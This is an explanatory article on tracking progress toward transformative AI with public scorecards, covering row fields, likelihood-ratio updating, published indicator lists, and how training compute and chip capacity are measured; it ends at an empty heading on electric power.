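# Tracking progress toward transformative AI with signposts, baselines, targets and probabilities

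## What a signpost scorecard contains

A signpost scorecard is a public table for tracking the development of artificial intelligence. Each row covers one signpost, an observable quantity or event that gives evidence about how fast AI is developing or which path it is taking. Examples include the computing power used in the largest training runs and a company's first published safety test. The row also lists the signpost's starting value, a target value and date, a forecaster's probability that it will reach the target by then, and the latest measurement. Forecasting groups, research institutes and individual bloggers publish tables of roughly this kind because the event most of their readers care about, the arrival of transformative AI, can't be measured directly.

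### Transformative AI and the lack of a single gauge

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines AI by its effects, whereas the better-known term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to abilities, roughly those of a system that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The AI Alignment Forum's reference entry *Transformative AI* draws the same contrast. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that terms like AGI imply that the systems to worry about are human-like or very general, but a narrower system might still upend an economy.

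Writers use "transformative AI" in different senses. According to *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI*, some mean a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, which is much smaller than an industrial revolution. A scorecard's builders have to choose one sense and write it down, because small differences in wording change forecasts a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, gives an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

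Open Philanthropy also used its definition to make a forecast 20 years ahead, giving at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The forecast has a forecaster, a date, a deadline and a probability, but it includes nothing to check in the meantime. Even in 2036, a single outcome will hardly test a forecast of 10%.

Growth statistics would show the change last, even though some forecasters define "transformative" as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments that people often conflate: when the first system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; when businesses and consumers use it widely; and when the effects appear in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. When American factories electrified, two to four decades passed between first adoption and productivity gains across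 the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be much shorter, though nobody knows by how much. So an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

A capability test is also a poor gauge on its own, because AI systems' abilities are uneven. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to general competence or far from it, depending on what the other 20% are. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise triangulating from several imperfect signals, and a scorecard is one way to do that in public.

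### One row, field by field

The example row below, shown as it might have stood in July 2023, tracks scores on MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It uses MMLU because Sarma and colleagues give "Will an AI system score above 90 percent on MMLU by 2025?" as an example of a well-specified question. Nobody would add this row to a scorecard today, because frontier models have long since saturated the test, scoring too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. The scores are real, but the resolution rule, the forecaster, her probabilities and the log entry are invented.

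| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signpost | Best MMLU score of any AI system |
| Unit | Percent of questions answered correctly |
| Source | Developers' technical reports |
| Baseline | About 43% (GPT-3, 2020) |
| Target | Above 90%, before 1 January 2025 |
| Resolution rule | The highest score that a developer publishes before the deadline, for a model open to the public, decides |
| Probability | 75% (J. Doe, 1 June 2023); 60% (J. Doe, 14 July 2023) |
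| Current reading | 86.4% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| Change log | 12 July 2023: "by 2025" replaced with "before 1 January 2025" |

The choice of signpost and unit matters. "Best score of any system" tracks the frontier, while an average over the models people actually use would be lower and rise more slowly. A percentage also has a ceiling, unlike compute or money. GPT-4 had covered 43.4 of the 47 points between baseline and target, or 92% of the distance, but many of the frontier models that followed still scored in the high 80s. The distance covered is a poor guide to the time remaining when the last few points differ in kind from the first forty.

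The source field names who produces the number. Developers often report benchmark scores obtained with unusual prompting, and outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores for the same model. If a row takes its baseline from one and its current reading from the other, part of the difference comes from the change of source.

A baseline is the starting value against which the scorecard measures change, given with its date and source. In this example, the baseline shows that the MMLU score doubled to 86.4% in about three years. A target is the value that the signpost is to reach by a stated date, and it can come from a trend, a scenario, a threshold or a pledge. The target here is a threshold, the score of about 90% that human experts achieve on MMLU.

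The resolution rule states in advance which source and which interpretation of the wording decide whether the target was met. Even the well-specified question needed one, because "by 2025" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and AI can change a lot in a year. The rule also has to define "an AI system". In 2025 Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, tuned for conversational style and substantially different from the model it released. The rule in the table would exclude such a score, whereas a vaguer rule would leave people to argue about it after the event, when they already know which answer suits them.

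A resolution rule can establish that a score passed 90%, but not that the score reflects the ability people hoped it measured. When researchers hid answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen test material in training. Doubts about what a score means belong in a note beside the row.

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 100%, or a set of quantiles (the dates by which the forecaster thinks the event is 25% likely, 50% likely and so on), that a named forecaster gives on a stated date. The name lets others compile the forecaster's track record. The date shows which version of the question the forecaster was answering. J. Doe lowered her forecast from 75% to 60% after the clarification of 12 July removed a possible year. Both forecasts stay in the row, because if the keeper of the table had overwritten the first,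 a reader would have mistaken the drop for pessimism about AI.

The change log makes this visible by recording every edit to a definition, source, rule or target. Its most important entries are series breaks, which are changes in the method for measuring a signpost that make later values not comparable with earlier ones. Many scorecards also add a status label to the current reading, such as "on track" or "behind". The label is a convenience that readers can check against the other fields.

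### Four families of signpost

The inputs to building AI are compute (computing power), electricity and money. They are comparatively easy to observe, and the research group Epoch AI publishes regularly updated data on compute, hardware efficiency, power consumption and training costs. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals, and rate the robustness of specific predictions of the date of AGI as low. Their rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. A robust signal can still predict poorly, because compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability, and many investors can make the same mistake.

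Capability signposts record what AI systems can do under test. They include benchmark scores and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Because the success rate is part of the signpost, horizons at 50% and 80% success go in separate rows.

Signposts of economic use measure how people use AI systems and what they gain from them, such as the share of firms that deploy AI, how often developers use it, or productivity. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, recurs in the forecasting literature. It can fall below 1, as in a randomised trial of early-2025 tools by the evaluation group METR, where experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI.

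The last family, safety and governance, covers what developers and governments do about the risks. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Rows about these frameworks usually record whether an event has happened, and their targets come from pledges. They mainly track the conditions under which AI arrives rather than how fast it arrives. Such rows are easy to leave out. For example, the indicators that Sarma and colleagues propose cover novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic utility, compute investment and capabilities relevant to national security, but not whether developers keep their promises.

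The categories can overlap. Automation of AI research counts as a capability when an evaluator gives research tasks to an AI agent and scores the results, and as economic use when a laboratory measures the share of its code that agents wrote. A scorecard can include both rows, provided that nobody treats them as independent evidence.

### Leading and lagging signposts

A leading signpost moves before the outcome of interest, and a lagging one moves after it. Whether a signpost is leading or lagging depends on which outcome is being tracked. Chip orders lead benchmark scores, which lead adoption, which leads productivity statistics. A benchmark score is a leading signpost for someone worried about jobs, but it may already be the outcome for someone worried about what a model could help a weapon builder do.

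Earlier signposts are more ambiguous. Spending on data centres can precede a breakthrough or a crash, whereas a jump in national productivity would be much clearer evidence but leave much less time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues therefore match signposts to decisions. In their scheme, security measures should follow demonstrated capability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, while labour policies can take effect once AI has visibly affected jobs and wages. They add that retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to legislate, so governments have to build them before the lagging signposts move. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant signpost for sudden gains, and AI companies hold most of the data on it.

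### From canaries to rows

In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a noted sceptic of AI risk, published an early list of signposts that would warn people superintelligence was close. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air, and named four: programs that formulate their own learning problems, self-driving cars at human level, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a program sustains a substantive conversation. He excluded the full Turing test, a lagging signpost, because he reasoned that human-level AI would already have arrived by the time a machine passed it.

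His critics applied the same reasoning to his own list. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, which reprints the article with comments, largely accepts the first, third and fourth canaries as signs that human-level AI is near, but questions how they could leave the "ample time" to prepare that Etzioni claimed. If preparation takes many years, a warning that arrives when human-level AI is near is too late. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, partly defends him by arguing that engineers will have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem by the time self-driving cars and AI doctors are in practical use. The post concedes that whether those solutions would work for more general systems is a separate debate.

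The canaries would leave most of a scorecard row empty because they have no unit, baseline or deadline. Nor could two people independently grade "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". The one canary with a ready-made test has a further problem. Etzioni used a Winograd schema, a sentence in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to, to show how little the voice assistant Alexa understood. A reader of the *Response* pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the best machine score on such schemas from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for humans. Another replied that such a rigid test format encourages people to build systems that are good at the format.

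In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed that experts map which milestones depend on which others, and use those that underpin many others as canaries. They also argued that existing surveys of arrival dates could not explain why experts disagreed or what would change their minds, and that projects measuring progress did not try systematically to decide which measurements mattered.

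Later writers asked for milestones that are unambiguous and hard to meet by accident. "An AI publishes a book" is too easy to meet, because a program called Racter did it in 1984 with a novelty book that sold because a program had written it. By 2026, Sarma and colleagues were calling for standard question formats, standard resolution criteria and integrated dashboards. Their own indicator table has a column for current status but none for targets or probabilities. This is partly deliberate. They warn against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, since AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. Yet they also recommend concrete triggers for rethinking assumptions, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A scorecard target can prompt that kind of rethinking without setting off an automatic response.

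### The kinds of public tracker

Public trackers come in about five kinds, and each fills in a different part of a scorecard row. The first kind, scenario gradings, compares a published scenario with events. The best known check the dated figures in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. They sometimes summarize the result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as in the scenario.

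Prediction ledgers start from claims someone has made. The annual State of AI Report closes with predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Several outsiders have graded the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). *How did Leo do* gives each prediction a card with the current reality, charts and sources. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) assigns verdicts such as "on track" and "open", and states in advance what evidence would change each one. These conditions are close to a resolution rule, but Edison wrote them two years after the predictions and, as the post discloses, with considerable AI assistance.

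| Kind of tracker | What it shows | Fields it has | Fields it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario gradings (*AI 2027*) | A scenario's dated figures beside what happened | Signpost, target with date, current reading | Probability for each row, resolution rule fixed in advance |
| Prediction ledgers (Edison, State of AI Report) | Claims from an essay or annual report, each with a verdict | Target, current reading; in Edison's case also a change log | Probability, dated baseline |
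| Arrival-date dashboards (Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi combined) | Crowd forecasts of when AGI arrives | Probability with date, resolution rule for each question | Baseline, reading of any quantity along the way |
| Expert panels (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts' probabilities for AI milestones, over repeated surveys | Target with date, probability with forecaster and date | Continuously updated current reading |
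| Company safety grades (Future of Life Institute) | Letter grades for AI developers | Signpost, source, current reading | Target with date, probability |

A row that combines a scenario's target, a platform's probability and an evaluator's reading works only if all three refer to the same thing, and often they don't. Metaculus, for example, has to define AGI by criteria that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this narrower definition probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. A chart that combines platforms therefore averages different definitions as well as different opinions.

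Edison points out that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which biases the choice of rows in any scorecard towards quantities and away from strategic claims that may matter more.

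## Choosing signposts that tell fast progress from slow

A scorecard row helps in judging the pace of AI only if its reading is more likely in one future than in another. A clear unit, a dated baseline and a sound resolution rule are not enough. A scorecard's builders therefore need to describe the possible futures before they choose the rows.

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) describes a slow scenario and then a fast one. In the slow scenario, AI keeps improving at self-contained problems with checkable answers but struggles with long, messy ones. Self-contained problems make up only part of most jobs, which limits the gains. If AI did half of a job instantly, the job would still take half as long as before. AI makes the people looking for new breakthroughs only twice as fast. By 2035 it is at least as much a part of daily life as the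 smartphone, but society works much as it did before. In the fast scenario, AI does a growing share of AI research, computing power makes up for shortages of data and talent, and progress accelerates. Even then, Newman has trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several strokes of luck. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, so his fast scenario leads to something close to transformative AI.

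### How far a reading should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives the fast path a probability of 30% and the slow path 70%. She thinks a signpost has a 60% chance of reaching its target on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow path. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 300 would be fast and 700 slow, and the signpost would reach its target in 180 of the fast ones and 140 of the slow ones. If it reaches the target, 180 of the 320 remaining futures are fast, so her probability of the fast path rises from 30% to about 56%. If it misses, 120 fast futures and 560 slow ones remain, so her probability of the fast path falls to about 18%.

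Odds make the calculation quicker:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading on the fast path divided by its probability on the slow path. A hit has a 60% chance on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow path, so its ratio is 3, which turns odds of 3:7 into 9:7. A miss has chances of 40% and 80%, so its ratio is one half, which turns 3:7 into 3:14. When a hit is equally likely on both paths, the ratio is 1, and even an impressive hit doesn't change the forecast.

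| Type of signpost (prior for the fast path: 30%) | Chance of a hit, fast path | Chance of a hit, slow path | Forecast after a hit | Forecast after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Near-certain on both paths | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Dramatic milestone | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |
| Minimum requirement | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |

A dramatic milestone would be strong evidence if it happened, but its absence means very little, because it probably wouldn't have happened on the fast path either. A sceptic who fills a scorecard with such milestones will record misses for years without learning much. When a signpost is a minimum requirement for fast progress, a miss is more informative than a hit, and Newman's list consists largely of such requirements. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on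 more or less all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not imminent.

The percentages are judgements, and the forecast is sensitive to them. If the forecaster had put the chance of a hit on the slow path at 40% instead of 20%, a hit would have raised her forecast only to 39%. She should write down her estimates for both paths before the reading comes in, because afterwards she could easily persuade herself that a hit was always likely.

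### Signposts that both sides expect

Many well-known benchmarks are poor signposts for telling fast progress from slow. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual, year-on-year improvement like that of earlier technologies. Asterisk's 2025 article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the two sides, treats the saturation of existing benchmarks as likely. A signpost based only on whether a benchmark will saturate therefore can't separate the two views, but adding a date might, if one side expects saturation clearly sooner.

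Sarma and colleagues find the same overlap in the dispute over whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will carry over to unfamiliar tasks once training runs cost $10 billion or more, so Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for that. However, nobody has a settled way to distinguish real generalisation from skilful recombination of training material.

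Economic statistics can also be ambiguous because productivity gains can lag well behind adoption, as they did with electricity. Flat productivity could therefore mean either that AI is spreading slowly or that a large transformation is in its early stages. Newman makes a similar point about adoption. Regulation and entrenched interests can hold back the use of AI without slowing its development, whereas inertia among users might mean that the systems are still too inflexible to fit into existing work.

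### What the published lists contain

Besides Newman's indicators and the table in Sarma and colleagues' review, two lists are useful to a builder. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and asked what milestones would signal a rapid acceleration. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) gave economists four categories to monitor.

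| Proposal | What to watch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Newman | Reasoning beyond maths and code; agents that handle long tasks; resistance to trickery; adoption beyond enthusiasts; larger models; data-centre spending; a major breakthrough each year | AI's contribution to AI research, which outsiders may not be able to see; numerical targets for most items |
| Sarma and colleagues | Novel reasoning; share of AI research automated; productivity and depth of adoption; cost of training runs and the returns to them; security-relevant capabilities | Length of task AI can complete, which the review recommends elsewhere; deadlines |
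| Field and colleagues (interviewees) | Long autonomous tasks; large amounts of correct code; AI-designed training methods; researcher productivity; loss of insight into how models work; companies withholding their best models | Investment; adoption outside AI research |
| Korinek | Research breakthroughs; product releases; deployment across the economy; financial markets | Thresholds and dates |

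All four sources treat AI that speeds up AI research as especially important. Korinek calls such advances a particularly important kind of breakthrough, and Newman thinks the most important question is probably how much AI is speeding up AI research. He leaves it off his list because he wanted indicators that the public could observe. The interviews support his concern, since 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, public benchmark results could stall even while progress is fast, because the best systems would no longer be public. One interviewee, a forecaster, therefore proposed treating internal-only deployment of very advanced systems as itself a sign of fast progress.

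Field and colleagues heard coding ability named as a milestone in eight interviews, more than any other. One professor's version was a model that writes 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. A researcher at an AI company wanted to see a 40-hour time horizon and guessed that it was about five doublings away. At the rate he assumed, one doubling every four months, that 32-fold increase would take 20 months. This milestone is at least easy to put in a row, whatever the limits of time horizons as a measure.

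The interviewees largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and maths, but disagreed about what would happen once it could develop AI autonomously. Signposts about coding therefore probably separate their views less well than signposts about research judgement. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. One industry researcher said he would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models improved at evaluating research ideas in fields they had not trained on. Another participant suggested watching for an AI system that devises a new approach to post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training) and shows that it works on a large model.

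Existence proofs, which are demonstrations that AI can do a piece of research at all, came up in five interviews. A nonprofit researcher gave the example of a system that trains a 7-billion-parameter model with almost no human help, even if it can't do so reliably. Such a demonstration is easy to recognise, but it could well happen on the slow path too, because many teams can try many times and one success is enough. Newman's stricter signpost requires that people use AI for progressively longer tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost.

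Even direct evidence of automated research would leave some doubt about whether progress is speeding up. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may need more automation just to keep up the current pace of progress. A row on the share of research that AI performs therefore needs a second row on whether results are arriving faster.

Investment appears in every list except the interviewees'. Newman reads geometrically rising capital spending as a sign of both available resources and companies' confidence. Sarma and colleagues add that a company may spend to keep a rival from reaching transformative AI first, regardless of when it expects the technology to arrive. Korinek also watches share prices and interest rates, which may rise when investors expect faster growth, but he warns that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts.

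None of the four lists gives the probability of each reading on each path, so anyone who borrows from them has to supply those probabilities. Newman comes closest because he describes both paths and attaches dates to the fast one.

### When forecasters agree on the score but not on its meaning

Two people can give the same forecast for a benchmark and draw opposite conclusions from the result. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 AI forecasting survey uses Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 at the time of the exchange Epoch AI cites. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. One crucial difference between them is how much they infer about progress toward AGI from benchmark scores, since someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades.

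In a hypothetical example, Ann gives the fast path a 50% chance. She thinks a benchmark target has a 90% chance of being hit on that path and a 50% chance on the slow one. Ben gives the fast path a 20% chance and thinks the target has a 70% chance of being hit on either path. Both therefore forecast a 70% chance of a hit. Ann's probability of the fast path would rise to 64% if the target were hit and fall to 17% if it were missed, while Ben's would stay at 20% either way. A scorecard that published only their 70% forecasts would show none of this disagreement.

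The survey shows a weaker version of this pattern. Respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. The two groups' forecasts turned out about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of benchmark results did little to settle which group was right about the longer run.

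A scorecard can expose such disagreements if it records each forecaster's probability of a hit on each path. Sceptics can also nominate rows. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. "Fairly general" and "out of the box" would need a resolution rule, but a signpost that a sceptic has chosen is valuable because he can't easily dismiss a hit.

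### Rows that move together

Suppose a scorecard has rows for training compute, AI chips in use and data-centre power, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If all three hit their targets and the forecaster multiplies the ratios, her odds of the fast path rise from 3:7 to 81:7, or from 30% to 92%. But companies that build large data centres also buy chips, draw power and train large models. If the three rows always hit or miss their targets together, they are one piece of evidence, and she should apply the ratio only once, which gives 56%.

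Real rows usually fall in between. To measure how much a new row adds, the forecaster should assume that the earlier row has already hit its target and then ask how likely the new hit is on each path. If chip numbers have hit their target, a hit on power might be 90% likely on the fast path and 80% likely on the slow one. The ratio is then only 1.125, and the second hit raises her probability of the fast path from 56% to 59%. Extra compute rows can still help catch a measurement error in one of them, but they do little to show what the compute will achieve. A grading of *AI 2027* that averages its rows therefore gives compute more weight with each compute row it adds, even when that row adds little evidence.

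Capability rows have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, correlate closely with scores on tests of machine learning, software engineering and cybersecurity. A single underlying capability may drive all of them. Five benchmarks can therefore provide little more information than one, even if they come from different fields.

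Opinions can be correlated as well. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones predicting the earliest arrival dates, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their predictions. Forecasters and AI companies also share social circles and incentives, so they can make the same mistake. A builder can group related rows and update the forecast once for the whole group. Better still, the builder can look for rows with different causes. Interest rates, for example, reflect the expectations of many people outside the AI field, although they also move for many reasons unrelated to AI.

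### The pull toward what is easy to count

Near-duplicate rows tend to cluster where data are plentiful. Someone building a table of signposts can fill it with benchmark scores in an afternoon, while finding out how AI changes a research team's week may take months and the team's cooperation. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that heavy reliance on benchmarks leads people to overestimate AI's effect on the world. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, says this happens because the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work.

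RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that METR created to measure the automation of AI research, is a good example. Epoch AI points out that its tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI can automate AI research. Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast benchmark scores fairly well and real-world effects less well, perhaps partly because good data on those effects was scarcer. A scorecard made up of benchmarks could thus earn a reputation for accuracy on questions that matter less. AI companies' revenue is also easy to count, but unlike a benchmark score, it reflects what customers pay for.

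Popular rows can also lose value over time. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Many companies optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise scores on it. This effort makes a hit more likely on the slow path too, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1.

Making a signpost more precise can make it less relevant, even when nobody is gaming the measure. Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews raised this problem about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The more concretely someone defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. Someone choosing signposts faces the same trade-off between "AI automates AI research", which is too vague to grade, and a RE-Bench score, which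 anybody can grade but which measures something narrower.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics closer to the real question, including how researchers divide their time and how much of AI research spending goes to capital. It recommends that companies and outside organisations start tracking them and that governments support the effort. These metrics need the same test as any others, since a rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or just that companies are buying more chips. Even so, a scorecard should give each metric a row and mark it "no public reading" until somebody publishes the data, so that readers can see what they don't know. If a benchmark took the metric's place, they might think somebody had measured it.

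### A checklist for accepting a row

1. Write down the two paths that the row is meant to separate.
2. Estimate the chance of a hit on each path by the deadline. Reject the row if neither a hit nor a miss would move the forecast by at least five percentage points, a rough cut-off that builders can adjust.
3. Ask an optimist and a sceptic for the same two estimates. If they disagree about what a hit would mean, publish both sets.
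4. Look for other explanations of the reading, such as companies training for the test or keeping their best systems private.
5. Assume that the related rows have already hit their targets and estimate again. If the new row now adds little, put it in their group or drop it.
6. If the row is a stand-in for something harder to measure, name the harder thing beside it and give that its own row, even a blank one.

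## Measuring compute, power and prices

The inputs to AI may be comparatively easy to observe, but each common term for them covers several quantities. In November 2026 the world's largest AI data centre was in Indiana by electric power and in Tennessee by computing capacity. The price of AI has fallen 50-fold a year on one measure and may have risen on another. Anyone building a signpost therefore has to choose the exact quantity before looking up a number.

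### Training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that chips perform to train a model. It is an amount of work, whereas FLOP per second is a speed, though writers often use "FLOPS" for both.

There are two ways to estimate it. The first starts from the model:

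training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the chips perform about two FLOP per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts.

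The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maker's figure for the most FLOP per second a chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that peak the developer achieves. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%. The run uses 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This matches the previous example because both describe the same invented run. If the two methods give different totals for a real model, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

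Errors in these inputs multiply. If an outsider knows only that the developer used 80,000 to 120,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, the run could have used anything from 1.2 × 10^26 to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of five. The peak speed is also ambiguous, because many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. It is also unsafe to assume a standard duration, because longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

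The main public source for training compute is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, which goes back to 1950. The first model in it estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These counts include only publicly announced, notable models whose compute can be estimated. If more developers kept their figures secret, the count could flatten while training runs kept growing.

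No developer seems to have published the inputs to either formula for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and the figures that circulate online rest on guesses about model size and training data. A company could therefore train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without anyone outside knowing, so a row on whether anyone will do so by a given date may never resolve.

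Extrapolation can't reliably replace missing compute figures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) to continue the pattern, but it reversed it. Anyone who had filled in the row from the trend would have recorded a target as met by a training run that never took place.

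Estimates of training compute also depend on what counts as training. Developers now use a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Generating those attempts takes compute that the six-times formula leaves out. The resolution rule should specify whether this compute counts, and should void the row if a named source has published no estimate by, say, a year after the deadline. A scorecard that counts a void row as a miss will understate progress.

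### Stand-ins for an undisclosed training run

The closest substitute is the total compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five developers, using financial filings, power disclosures, analysts' figures and research on individual data centres. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would supply the same compute.

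| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much for these estimates to show which had more. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, and outsiders don't know the split.

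Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time in units of power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly a ninefold increase in two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over the same period, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A row in gigawatts would therefore show much slower growth than a row in H100-equivalents for the same fleet.

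A developer's total compute sets only a loose upper limit on the size of its largest training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, and most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI had used a tenth of its December 2025 fleet for one 90-day run at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Half the fleet would have given 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Total compute therefore can't show whether a training run has met a target of 10^27 FLOP, but it is reasonable to track in a separate row.

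Another candidate is the computing capacity of the largest single site. Epoch AI finds that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. More capacity at one site makes larger training runs easier, but the owner can also divide it among many users and tasks.

Data on chip shipments are more up to date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, puts Broadcom's third-quarter 2026 shipments of TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI, at roughly 800,000. The chip count understates the growth in computing power because Broadcom shipped more powerful models. The number of chips rose about 65% in a quarter, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

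Even computing power can understate what hardware can do for users, because running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. In November 2026, Epoch AI included these factors in a new index and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone. A scorecard that switched from one measure to the other would have a series break.

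The leading developers' compute can also grow faster than the world's supply of chips, as long as their share of that supply keeps rising. Epoch AI thinks their share may become much larger within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. Extending a developer's past growth into the 2030s assumes that chip production will speed up to match.

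### Electric power

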